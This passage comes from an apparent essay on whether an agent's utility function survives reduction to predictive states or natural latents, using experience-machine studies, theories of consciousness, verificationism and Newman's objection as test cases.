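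Participants in the studies by Hood and Bloom and by Gjersoe and colleagues always knew which object was the original. A secret swap would be a more direct test for causal states. If a child would object now to a swap that nobody will ever detect, her preference covers a distinction that will make no difference to anything she observes. The studies' results make such an objection likely, but the studies did not test for it.

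### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the best-known example in 1974. A machine could give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and once inside you would not remember having entered. Nozick asked whether you would plug in. In the 1974 version you choose two years of experiences at a time, and in the 1989 version you choose for life. Your experiences would contain no trace of the machine, but anyone outside could see your body attached to it.

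In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year students Nozick's 1974 scenario, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. This looks like strong evidence that people care about more than their experiences, but the philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who choose reality are only keeping the life they already have (status quo bias). In 2010 he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave it. The table compares his results with those of Weijers, of Smith, who repeated part of De Brigard's study with a more varied sample, and of Hindriks and Douven, who tested a shorter version of Nozick's scenario.

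| Choice | Researcher | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a machine that gives better experiences | Weijers | 84% |
| Enter a machine, shorter version | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Leave the machine for a worse life | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave the machine for a very different life | De Brigard | 41% |
| Leave the machine and start life anew | Smith | 29% |
| Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine | Weijers | 45% |

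If people cared only about reality, they would choose it whether they started inside or outside the machine, so status quo bias probably explains part of Nozick's result. But the 13% comes from three of 24 students, and leaving the machine meant giving up every relationship they knew. Smith's own experiments suggest that this loss exaggerated the apparent bias. And the 41% were willing to abandon their whole lives for one with no stated advantage except being real, though curiosity may have influenced some of them.

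Weijers tried to measure the bias more directly. In 2011 he asked students whether a stranger called Boris should connect to a machine. When Boris had no history with machines, 45 of 93 (48%) said yes. When he had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60%) said yes. Whether students were considering Boris or themselves made a larger difference, since only 16% of those considering themselves chose the machine in Nozick's scenario, compared with the 48% who chose it for Boris when he had no history with machines. This comparison is rough because the samples and wording differ. Asking what Boris should do also invites an opinion about which life is best for him, while asking students about themselves comes closer to the preferences that their own utility functions represent.

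This difference affects which answers count as errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that some people refused to plug in because of their duties, giving answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Philosophers testing a theory of well-being want to set these answers aside because the answers concern what is good for other people. For utility translation, they are some of the best evidence available, because a woman in the machine would have no experience of what happened to her real husband and son, yet she wants them to be well.

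Other answers are less useful because they reject the terms of the scenario. About a third of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study gave such reasons, including the worry that the machine might fail. Excluding them would leave roughly 44 of 57 students in favour of reality, or 77%. The philosopher Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either rejected part of the scenario or imagined features it did not have, compared with 39% of laypeople.

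Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. This rise is expected if people care about contact with the world, although a pill is also more familiar than a machine. A later study by Inglis, at a Chinese university, described a future in which every sentient being receives constant pleasure from a machine with no simulated world, and 5.3% called it a good future. This is evidence that people don't value pleasure alone, but it doesn't bear on idle distinctions, because such a future would feel very different from ordinary life.

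De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals, and points to people who find meaning in the online world Second Life. Those users know the world is simulated, and other people control many of the characters they meet, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they would accept being deceived about either fact.

The experiments could matter less for translating utility functions than for theories of well-being. Nozick's argument infers what is good for everyone from what most people prefer, so it is weaker if the majority preference is unstable. A utility function represents one agent's goals. If one person who understands the terms would leave the experience machine on reflection, a utility function defined only over her future experiences misrepresents her goals, even if everyone else would stay.

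The two lives in Nozick's scenario feel different from the inside, so it is still not an exact test of the constancy condition, and later philosophers compared lives with identical experiences. Shelly Kagan described two businessmen whose experiences are the same. The first is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, while the second man's family and colleagues are all deceiving him for their own gain. Any utility function that depends only on the businessman's experiences must rank the two lives equally. When Rowland asked people in 2017 which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90% picked the one in touch with reality.

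Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should pick reality, since doing so gives up no pleasure. Such a tiny preference would still fail the constancy test, but ignoring it would make little difference to what an agent does. Nozick's original choice is better evidence of how strong the preference is, because the people who refused the machine gave up pleasure to stay in the real world.

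## Conscious experience as a test case

Conscious experience is what it is like, from the inside, to be in pain or to see red. Many people value it above everything else. On some theories, however, a person's experiences could change or disappear without changing anything an outside observer can predict, so a minimal predictor would leave them out.

Suppose a nurse's utility is 1 if her patient is free of pain and 0 if he is not. She can observe what he says and does, ask him questions and give him drugs. Kosoy's instrumental states group his possible conditions into classes by what they would lead her to observe under every course of action. Even if she doesn't know which class he is in, her utility function can be defined on the classes if no class contains both a condition with pain and a condition without it. Whether any class contains both depends on what pain is.

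### Pain as a role

Functionalism identifies a mental state with the role it plays. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, complaints and attempts to make it stop. If the patient's pain goes away, nothing plays that role any more, and he will behave differently in at least some circumstances. The classes then separate pain from its absence, and the nurse can restate her utility function on them.

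But the classes have to be fine enough to distinguish pain from its absence. Suppose one drug has paralysed the patient for an operation and another will erase his memory of it. Pain could still have its usual causes and many of its usual effects inside his brain, but he lies still throughout and remembers nothing afterwards. If the nurse can reverse the paralysis at once, a patient in pain would cry out, so being in pain and not being in pain belong to different classes. If she has to wait for both drugs to wear off, the two lead to the same observations and fall into the same class. A monitor that recorded his brain activity would separate them again.

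Some functionalist theories define consciousness partly by what happens inside the system. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised areas. A machine that looked up every response in an astronomically large table could behave like a person without broadcasting anything. An observer who sees only behaviour would put the machine and the person in the same class, although the theory counts only the person as conscious.

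### Pain that has no effects

Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain activity causes experiences but experiences have no physical effects. On this view, if you could remove the patient's pain and leave his brain as it was, he would still wince and complain. A model in which pain can vary separately from the brain contains pairs of conditions that differ only in pain, and the reduction merges each pair.

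Less is lost if the link between brain and experience is fixed. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who expects systematic principles to connect the two. Suppose brain state s always comes with pain and brain state t never does. The pain predicts nothing by itself, but it always occurs with a brain state that does, so the nurse can assign 0 to s and 1 to t. This assignment survives as long as s and t lead to different observations.

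In this case, the reduction discards the question of which principle is true. If the nurse gives probability 0.8 to the principle above and 0.2 to its reverse, the best substitute assigns 0.2 to s and 0.8 to t. This preserves the expected utility of everything she might do, because none of her actions can change the principle. But both principles predict the same behaviour, so no observation will change her probabilities. A colleague who started with the opposite probabilities would use the same predictive states but try to bring about s.

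Chalmers goes further with his zombie argument. A zombie is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. When it touches a hot stove, it yells and pulls its hand away, but it feels nothing. He argues that we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, that they are therefore possible, and that experience must then be something beyond the physical facts. Others, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, deny that zombies are possible.

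A zombie is physically identical to its conscious twin but has no experience, so even a perfect brain scanner would leave them in the same class. No utility function defined on the classes can therefore favour rescuing the twin over the zombie. But Chalmers's argument requires only that zombies could exist under different laws of nature. An agent certain that its own world contains no zombies can give each class the conscious twin's utility and be right with probability 1.

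Another response is to deny that experience is idle. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) start from natural selection, which favours organisms that act to stay alive and reproduce. Such an organism sorts its sensory information by how good or bad it is, and they argue that only the qualitative aspect of this processing distinguishes one behavioural policy from another. If they are right, a change in experience changes what the organism is disposed to do, and that change would show up in the classes.

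### If the felt quality is an illusion

Illusionism denies that experience has the special felt quality that makes it seem so hard to explain. *No ghost in the machine* defends a strong version, in which explaining consciousness is a task for ordinary science, much as explaining life was. On this view, zombies lack nothing that we have, so the reduction discards nothing extra.

The nurse still has a translation problem. If her utility function referred to a felt quality that does not exist, then, like someone concerned for the happiness of ghosts, she has to work out what she cares about instead. She could choose the signals from damaged tissue, the patient's efforts to escape them, or his wish for them to stop. In most patients these occur together. But a patient on a strong painkiller might say that he still notices the pain and no longer minds it, and the nurse would have to decide whether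 he needs more help. Sufficiently fine predictive states can express any of these answers, but they don't determine which one she should choose.

### Swapped colours

Two people might agree about which things are red even though tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum. A reduction that maps the two people to the same state would preserve a utility function that depends only on whether people have experiences, but not one that depends on what those experiences are like.

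Few people care which colour experience a stranger has, but the same construction is more disturbing for pleasure and pain. It describes someone who smiles, asks for more and reports delight while feeling agony. The reduction would preserve that this person feels something, but not whether the feeling is pleasure or agony, which we would need to know to decide whether to give them more of it. A functionalist about pain rejects the case, because on that view whatever state plays the role of pleasure is pleasure.

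An undetectable swap must also preserve every relation between experiences that affects behaviour. If there were more distinguishable shades between the experiences of red and blue than between those of green and blue, a person with red and green swapped would sort paint samples differently. Such an asymmetry would leave only one possible matching, as the unequal state probabilities do in the Even process. If the experiences were perfectly symmetrical, more than one matching would remain possible, as with the two faces of the coin in the sealed box.

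### Two networks with the same behaviour

Doerig and colleagues reach a similar mismatch with systems that an engineer could build on a small scale, so their argument does not require believing in zombies or inverted spectra. They target *causal structure* theories, on which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. The best known is integrated information theory (IIT), which computes a number φ from these interactions and identifies consciousness with φ above zero. φ is positive in a recurrent network, where signals can return to the parts they came from, and zero in a feedforward network, where signals move only from input to output. IIT's 2014 statement, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, accepts this and calls feedforward networks "zombie" systems. Nothing inside such a network affects its input layer, and its output layer affects nothing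 inside, so the network does not form the kind of whole that the theory requires.

However, for any recurrent network there is a feedforward network that computes the same outputs from the same inputs, to any desired accuracy. For example, both kinds of network can receive ten binary digits in turn and output, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. A recurrent network can store the answer in a loop and update it with each digit, while a feedforward network can use ten layers, each of which updates the answer with one digit and passes it on.

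| | Recurrent network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Where it keeps the answer | in a loop | in the next layer |
| Report after each digit | even or odd | the same |
| State that an outside observer needs for prediction | position and parity | the same |
| φ | above zero | zero |

Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to people's reports.
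2. Every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Brain activity cannot serve as a sign of consciousness from the start, because its link to consciousness is what researchers are trying to discover.

A causal structure theory is false if it allows the feedforward copy to be conscious, and no experiment could support the theory if it rules this out.

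In one of their examples, a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says she hears the rain, but according to IIT, her experience of sound may be gone. Suppose her husband believes IIT and wants her to hear music. He would pay extra for a recurrent implant, but he would have no reason to if his utility function were restated in terms of her outward behaviour.

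The mismatch can also involve what a system experiences. You can insert a recurrent component into a feedforward network and then add layers that undo its effect on the output. Doerig and colleagues use this construction to describe a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, experiences the smell of ham. With a different component, φ can be as high as you like.

In humans the two kinds of evidence mostly agree. A feedforward copy of a recurrent network usually needs many more neurons, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull is likely to be recurrent. *Illuminating consciousness* reports that measurements of integrated information correlate with the level of arousal from coma to waking, though critics still call some of IIT's claims unfalsifiable. Outward behaviour could therefore be a good guide to φ for an agent that deals only with human patients, but it would be a poor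 one for artificial networks, since both feedforward and recurrent networks have played Atari games at a superhuman level.

### Looking inside the network

Several replies to Doerig and colleagues dispute that the networks are equivalent. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* says that unfolding a network the size of a human brain, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might take more than astronomical resources. It also says that the copies match only under the conditions for which they were built. If both networks are damaged or altered, they tend to diverge, and the feedforward one cannot repair itself. *Time consciousness* traces the dispute to the assumption that time is discrete, because the comparison covers only an input at one moment and an output at a later one. *When philosophical nuance matters* argues that the unfolding argument describes functions too coarsely. In a finer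 description, the pattern of connections could be part of the function, and IIT might then be compatible with functionalism.

The most direct reply is to reject the fourth premise and count measurements of the brain as evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) call for a science of causal structure theories that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a defence of IIT that says you may use what you know about a human's internal structure when comparing the human with a black box.

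Doerig and colleagues consider this circular, since only someone who already believes IIT would take a loop as a sign of consciousness. Circularity is a serious fault in a test of the theory but matters less in a translation, which only needs classes fine enough to state the utility function. If the wiring is among the observables, the two networks fall into different classes, and the husband can prefer the recurrent implant. His preference is justified only to the extent that he has good reasons for believing IIT, and scanning the implant will not give him more.

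### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the difficulty extends beyond causal structure theories. An experiment on a system produces a dataset o, made up of internal data o<sub>i</sub>, such as a brain scan, and reports and behaviour o<sub>r</sub>. The theory maps o<sub>i</sub> to a set of possible experiences, pred(o), and the experimenter infers an experience, inf(o), from o<sub>r</sub>. The result counts against the theory if inf(o) is not in pred(o).

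A substitution replaces the system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts entirely different experiences. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases. That experience can fit at most one of the two predictions, so at least one of the systems contradicts the theory. If any internal data can occur with any report, and the theory doesn't make the same prediction for everything, there is a substitution for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. They suggest that Turing machines and artificial neural networks could serve as substitutes for a brain.

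A theory can avoid substitutions if reports determine the internal data it uses, so that o<sub>i</sub> = f(o<sub>r</sub>) for some function f. Behaviourism does this, and Kleiner and Hoel think global workspace theory arguably does too. They prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify, because knowing which reports can occur is enough to work out whether a mismatch exists.

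Both results have counterparts in utility translation. Suppose the reduction keeps only o<sub>r</sub>, and the agent's utility depends on the experience its theory predicts. A substitution gives two situations in the same class with different predicted experiences, so a utility function that ranks those experiences differently fails the constancy test. If the reports determine o<sub>i</sub>, they also determine the predicted experience, and the utility function passes. Values are therefore sure to survive a reduction to behaviour under exactly the theories that Kleiner and Hoel consider untestable. Their theorems do not rule out intermediate theories, on which reports constrain the internal data without determining them.

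Researchers disagree about whether functionalism escapes this kind of argument. Doerig and colleagues exempt it from theirs, because unfolding changes a network's connections but not its function. They sketch a feedforward global workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other networks can read any layer. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replies by proposing a substitute, the shortest program that computes the same function as the original. If a theory's predictions change when this program replaces the original, the theory is open to mismatches. If they never change, they depend strictly on what the experimenter can observe from outside, and the details of the original program don't matter. A functionalist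 who cares how a mind computes its responses is therefore in much the same position as a supporter of IIT.

### One's own experience as data

Unlike the nurse, the patient can observe his own pain. If he counts his experiences among his observables, his prediction target includes his future experiences. Two implants that would feel different to him then lead to different futures, so his causal states separate them even if nobody else could tell them apart. The reduction to causal states therefore preserves his preferences about his own future pleasures and pains.

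This reply appeals to supporters of IIT, which starts from experience and works towards the brain. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that IIT cannot use this reply. They argue that if two systems can make the same reports while having different experiences, the reports do not depend on the experiences. IIT therefore makes consciousness epiphenomenal, and nobody could trust reports about it, including those on which IIT's own axioms rest.

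A similar problem arises for a decision-maker. An experience can guide a choice only if it affects the process that produces the choice. If pain has no physical effects, it leaves no record in the brain for the patient to consult when he chooses an implant. He would say he remembers the pain whether or not he had felt it. The first-person reply is therefore weakest on theories in which experience has no physical effects.

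It also does not extend to other people. The nurse can reason from her own case that when she winces, she is in pain. But in her, the behaviour, the functional role, the recurrent wiring and the living tissue all occur together. Her data therefore fit any theory that ties consciousness to one of these, and those theories have different implications for patients with feedforward implants. Bayne and Shea make the related point in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* that everyday signs of consciousness, such as speech and deliberate action, are hard to apply to infants and people with brain damage.

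Kleiner and Hoel reject the option of trusting reports only from humans, whose brains are alike. Under that restriction, for example, if an animal behaved as though in pain and a theory predicted no pain, the theory's prediction would automatically be accepted over the behavior. They also expect substitutions within human brains, since magnetic stimulation might alter the internal data while leaving the reports the same.

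The translation theorem for natural latents does not remove the difficulty. If the observables Alice and Bob must agree on include Alice's experiences, Bob has to agree with her about something that never appears in his data. He might agree by luck or because he shares her theory, but more observations would not lead him to agree.

### Is there a natural latent for consciousness?

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 post by someone learning the theory of natural latents, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep using examples such as gases and dogs and very rarely discuss ideas such as friendship. Its proposed list of test cases starts with balls and oranges and ends with concepts "with much less direct relationships to states of matter", including monogamy and consciousness. A follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, explains latent variables, mostly with examples about balls, but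 does not construct one for consciousness. A short search found no later attempt to construct one.

Kleiner and Hoel's comparison with temperature suggests why a theory of consciousness might be difficult to test. A physicist can measure the motion of a gas's molecules and, separately, read a thermometer, so a theory that connects the two can be checked independently. In the standard experiment on consciousness, the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the subject's report, and nothing measures the experience itself.

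A scan and a report both usually show, for example, whether a person is awake or in a coma, and this shared information could be part of an approximate natural latent. But a zombie would produce the same scan and report as its conscious twin, so a latent recoverable from either one alone would have the same value for the zombie and the twin. A functionalist could accept that latent as a measure of consciousness, while an epiphenomenalist could accept it only as a sign of consciousness.

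If IIT is right, the choice of observables causes a further problem. The theory concerns information that a whole system has and its parts lack. For example, two fair coin tosses together determine whether the coins match, but either toss alone leaves the chance of a match at one half. A variable like this fails the redundancy condition when the observables are two parts of the same brain. Two scans of the whole brain on different days would work better, because each would show the brain's connections. Those connections could be part of an approximate natural latent that a utility function could depend on, but the agent would still need a theory of consciousness to decide which connections to value.

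## Whether untestable distinctions should count

Merging two situations loses something only if the difference between them was meaningful, and a defender of minimal predictive states can deny that it was. If a value's content consists entirely of the predictions its terms support, then two situations that support the same predictions are one situation described in two ways. Assigning them different utilities would be like paying more for a dozen eggs than for twelve. On this assumption, a utility function that fails the constancy test was already faulty, and the reduction corrects it.

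Refusing to count untestable distinctions is verificationism applied to values. Verificationism is the doctrine that a statement has factual meaning only if some observation would count for or against it. The logical positivists, a group centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, used it to dismiss metaphysics.

### The doctrine and its two forms

In *Language, Truth, and Logic*, Ayer (1952) calls a sentence factually significant to a person only if she knows what observations would lead her to accept or reject it. If both the sentence and its denial fit any future experience she might have, then for her it is either a tautology or a "pseudo-proposition". This condition is very close to the definition of a predictively idle distinction.

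Ayer then relaxes the test in two ways. First, the observations need only be possible in principle. When he wrote, no rocket could take him to the far side of the Moon, but he knew what observations would settle whether it had mountains. He contrasts this with a metaphysician's claim that "the Absolute" enters into evolution but cannot itself evolve, which no conceivable observation could settle.

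The observations need not be conclusive either. A statement is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it for certain, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Ayer rejects strong verifiability as a requirement because no finite series of observations proves that arsenic is poisonous, and no amount of evidence makes a claim about the remote past certain. The requirement would also exclude the claim that the child has an infection, which no set of thermometer readings can prove.

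The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's views changed in a similar way. His early *Elimination of Pseudoproblems from the Theory of Knowledge* counts a statement as supported by an experience if it follows by deduction or induction from reports of that experience and earlier ones. *Testability and Meaning* replaces verification with gradually increasing confirmation, because a single sentence can imply more predictions than anyone could check, even infinitely many. It also separates testable sentences, which we know how to test, from confirmable ones, for which we know only what would confirm them. "The coin in the sealed box shows heads" is confirmable, though the agent outside cannot test it.

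Philosophers generally consider the search for such a criterion a failure. Lutz (2017) disagrees, arguing that only one of the many attempts has to succeed. *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* defends a version in which a meaningful sentence must affect communication in a way that shows up in probabilities.

Ayer's relaxed test protects most of the values that the reductions destroy:

| Valued fact | What would verify it | What drops it |
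|---|---|---|
| The stove is off | a look at the stove | the natural latent between the two cameras |
| The missing friend is happy | a visit | the causal states of the person who cares |
| The occupant of the sealed room is well | opening the door | the causal states of the agent outside |
| The coin in the sealed box shows heads | opening the box | the box's single causal state |
| A neighbour is not a zombie | nothing that anyone else could observe | any reduction to what others observe |

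Ayer's doctrine would justify only the last of these losses. To justify the others, a defender would have to count only observations that this particular agent will be able to make. That version implies that a claim about mountains on the far side of the Moon was meaningless until someone built a rocket that could get there.

The positivists also held that value judgements express attitudes and state no facts. A defender cannot use this to dismiss only idle values, because it applies equally to a preference for a healthy child. The important question is whether the situations that a preference ranks are really different, and this view of value judgements does not settle it.

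### The case for discarding idle distinctions

Someone who thinks untestable distinctions are meaningful may still have good reasons to leave them out of a utility function. A person pursuing an ordinary goal can see how far off she is and adjust, but she can't do this when the goal depends on an untestable distinction. In Kosoy's example, two hypotheses have opposite best policies, and an agent that always sees the same observation knows no more about which one is true after a million steps than after one.

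No one can teach an idle distinction by example, either. Putnam (1965) observes in *Brains and Behavior* that a teacher can point to something red but can point to a standard pain only by pointing to behaviour, and an idle distinction doesn't even offer behaviour to point to. If a teacher showed a pupil a thousand sealed boxes, each labelled "heads" or "tails", the pupil would have nothing to connect the labels with.

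Untestable distinctions also multiply quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no facts that predict nothing split each predictive class into 1,024 situations. A utility function may give each situation a different number, though no evidence favours one over another within the class. The stakes of an untestable distinction can also be as large as you like. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, imagines undetectable demons that will torture an astronomical number of people, somewhere you can never check, if you ever say the word "Niblick". If you give the demons any fixed probability above zero, a large enough number of victims outweighs every reason for saying the word, but other demons might do the same if you never say it.

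The argument from feedback is weaker than it looks, because an agent can learn how its actions work in one place and rely on that knowledge in another. A father who sends money to his missing daughter has seen many other payments arrive. A teacher can explain heads and tails with an open box before closing the lid. This reply doesn't work for the demons, because nobody has observed anything that indicates what they would do.

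### Single sentences and whole theories

Ayer paired each sentence with its own observations. Quine objected that we can test sentences against experience only in groups. "The child has an infection" predicts a high thermometer reading only if the thermometer works and the child has not just had a cold drink. If the reading is normal, the parent can reject either the claim that the child has an infection or the assumption that the thermometer works. The word "infection" has no set of predictions of its own, so predictions cannot determine the content of a value that uses it.

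A defender can reply by applying the criterion to whole models. Causal states already work this way, since they come from a model's complete forecasts and assign no predictions to individual terms. But the defender must then claim that any two models with the same predictions have the same meaning. Quine's 1975 paper *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*, which Wentworth and Lorell cite for the problem of indeterminacy, is about models that make the same predictions. The defender's claim is plausible for the two models of the sealed coin, which differ only in labels, but harder to accept for the generators G and G′, which also make the same predictions but differ in more than labels.

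Whether a distinction is idle also depends on the theory, and theories change. Putnam gives the example of polio. After researchers traced the disease to a virus, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. Suppose an earlier doctor wanted to eradicate polio in particular. She suspected that some of her patients had a different disease, but expected the two diseases to look the same in every respect. A reduction of her model would have merged them. Once the virus was known, her restated goal could not have distinguished polio from the other disease, although her original goal could. Utility functions need translating when the world model changes, so it is risky to drop a distinction only because it made no difference to the old model's predictions.

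People also misjudge which distinctions are untestable. A favourite classroom example of an untestable hypothesis is that everything doubled in size last night. Putnam points out that if the speed of light did not double as well, light would seem to travel at half its former speed this morning.

### Pain that nobody shows

Logical behaviourism, which some of the Vienna positivists developed around 1930, treats statements about minds as statements about actual and possible behaviour. Putnam argues against it by imagining *super-spartans*, who have trained themselves never to wince or scream, though they will calmly say that they are in agony. After millions of years, their children are born with the same self-control, so nobody in the community shows any natural sign of pain. If one adult gave up this ideal of self-control and began to scream, he might report that his pains were no worse than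 before. A behaviourist would then have to say that it is proper to attribute pain to the whole species only because this one convert lived.

In a further case, the inhabitants of the *X-world* suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. The behaviourist answers that nobody could distinguish them from people who really feel no pain, so the supposed difference is meaningless.

Putnam does not need to reject the premise that untestable claims are meaningless, because he thinks the claim that X-worlders feel pain is testable. Suppose scientists detect waves from human brains and find a simple way to decode them into the person's unspoken thoughts. The same method, applied to an X-worlder, yields coherent complaints about unbearable pain. Scientists have not checked the method independently on X-worlders, but physicists also infer from sunlight that the Sun contains cadmium without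 having heated cadmium there. The inference could still turn out to be wrong, since a second kind of wave might decode into X-worlders laughing at how they had fooled the scientists. Until something like that happens, Putnam's rule is not to postulate unknown differences without a reason.

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends a weaker behaviourism, in which a mental state must make some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave but needn't produce any particular behaviour. Super-spartans meet this condition, because one who gave up the ideology would scream. A nurse's predictive classes could therefore separate an X-worlder in pain from one who feels nothing, if they cover what she would observe if she scanned his brain or changed his beliefs. Putnam's cases refute the reduction of mental states to ordinary behaviour, but not to everything that anyone could observe.

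### Beyond the horizon

Some facts lie outside even that wider reduction. Suppose you send a photon into the empty space between superclusters of galaxies. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can affect you. Yudkowsky asks whether you should believe that the photon then vanishes.

His answer uses Solomonoff induction, which measures the complexity of a theory by the length of a computer program that simulates it and gives shorter programs higher prior probabilities. More photons need more memory but no more code. A law that deletes photons at the horizon does need more code, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. If the law takes ten bits, the theory that includes it starts out 1,024 times less likely than the one without it, and no observation will ever close the gap. (Not everyone accepts this measure. One commenter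 suggested that memory should count a little as well.)

The photon beyond the horizon is an *implied* invisible, because its existence follows from testable laws. If you believed for no reason that a speck of dust had absorbed it, the speck would be an *additional* invisible. Yudkowsky would leave the probabilities of additional invisibles at their prior values and not keep track of them. This avoids most of the clutter that idle distinctions could create, though he concedes that the demons are an exception in theory.

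The same reasoning applies to a spaceship that sets out to found a colony in a supercluster so distant that no message can get back once it arrives. According to *The Fabric of Real Things*, it is true but untestable that the ship still exists after it crosses the horizon. One commenter on the earlier post saw no point in arguing about this, since a person who thinks the universe ends at the horizon expects the same experiences as everyone else. But that person would refuse to pay for the ship, while an altruist who accepts ordinary physics might fund it.

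A weak verificationist can accept the colony, because experience supports the laws of physics and the laws imply that the ship continues. Causal states impose a stricter condition. Let F be the fact that the colony thrives. Evidence bears on F if

P(F | past) ≠ P(F),

and F is predictively idle if

P(future | past, F) = P(future | past).

A minimal predictive state can omit a distinction even when there is evidence about it. For example, a successful launch is evidence that a colony will thrive, but whether it does makes no difference to what the people left behind will observe later.

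Suppose Ana values a thriving colony at 100, gives it a probability of 0.9 if the ship leaves, and counts the launch itself as a loss of 20. Launching is worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 to her. If Earth keeps a record of the launch, her causal states distinguish launching from staying, and she can preserve her choice by assigning them 70 and 0. But she needed the full model to calculate the 70. Bo shares her values and all her predictions, but his model includes the extra law, under which the ship vanishes, so he values launching at −20. Ana and Bo have identical causal states, so those states give no reason to prefer 70 to −20. The reason to prefer Ana's number is that her theory is simpler, and the reduction to causal states discards the theory.

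### Newman's objection

Ana might try to keep the unobserved part of her theory by describing only its structure. Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that structure is all we know of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if you can pair their members one to one so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if you draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

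Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that saying *some* relation gives a collection a particular structure tells us almost nothing about the collection, because any collection with the right number of members has such a relation. Suppose the structure requires one of four objects to be related to each of the other three, with no other pairs related. If we name the objects *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has this structure. We could try to count only important relations, but Newman saw no way to rank the importance of relations among things that nobody perceives. If Russell is right, all we can know about the unperceived world is how many things it contains.

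A utility function that refers to "whatever plays this role in the new model" has the same weakness. If the new model has enough states, something will play the role, and usually many different things will.

Even with the observables named, a theory's structure constrains only the observations and the number of unobservable things. A Ramsey sentence keeps a theory's observational terms and replaces its theoretical terms with "there exist relations such that…". Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proves that this sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that gets the observable facts right and contains the right number of unobservable things. The harder direction of the proof pairs the model's unobservable things one to one with the real ones and copies every theoretical relation across the pairing. The copied relations make the theory true of the real world.

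Natural latents avoid this problem because their definition leaves no relation free to vary. The joint distribution of the observables determines, up to labels, how to read the latent off each one. Ketland's proof rearranges relations among unobservable things, which cannot change which words are in Arabic script. The translation theorem also covers every mediator Bob could use, even one as contrived as Newman's alphabets.

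However, Alice and Bob must share the observables themselves, not just their structure. Suppose Bob observes something other than dictionary words, but his table of possible pairs has the same form as Alice's, with three equally likely blocks of the same size and internal pattern. There are then 3! = 6 ways to match Alice's blocks to Bob's, and at most two of them map Alice's "Arabic" to what she would have wanted. Newman's own remedy for Russell's account was to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as nearness in space and time.

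The protection also covers only what can be determined from the observables. A preference about a gas's temperature survives a change of theory, but a preference about whether heat is moving molecules or a weightless fluid may not.

Russell's view still has defenders. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Newman's argument. If we know only that some relations satisfy the theory, then we know only how many objects there are. If our knowledge singles out one structure up to isomorphism, it is far from trivial, but it leaves out the identity of the objects. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never shows structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. Such claims may be enough for science, but a utility function can depend entirely on the identity of the objects, as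 with the two faces of the sealed coin.

### Meaningless or merely untranslatable

Verificationism claims that an untestable distinction is meaningless. A more modest, practical claim is that nobody can guarantee that such a distinction will translate into another model. Wentworth and Lorell prove a precise version of the practical claim without assuming anything about meaning.

Suppose Alice's latent combines two facts: whether the hall light in the house with two cameras is on, and whether a hidden coin shows heads. Her latent mediates between the two camera pictures, as the theorem requires, because the pictures are independent given the state of the light. Bob might use a latent that records only the light. Alice cannot recover the face of the coin from his latent, so she has no guarantee of translation. This doesn't imply that the coin has no face, or that Alice is confused to care about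 it.

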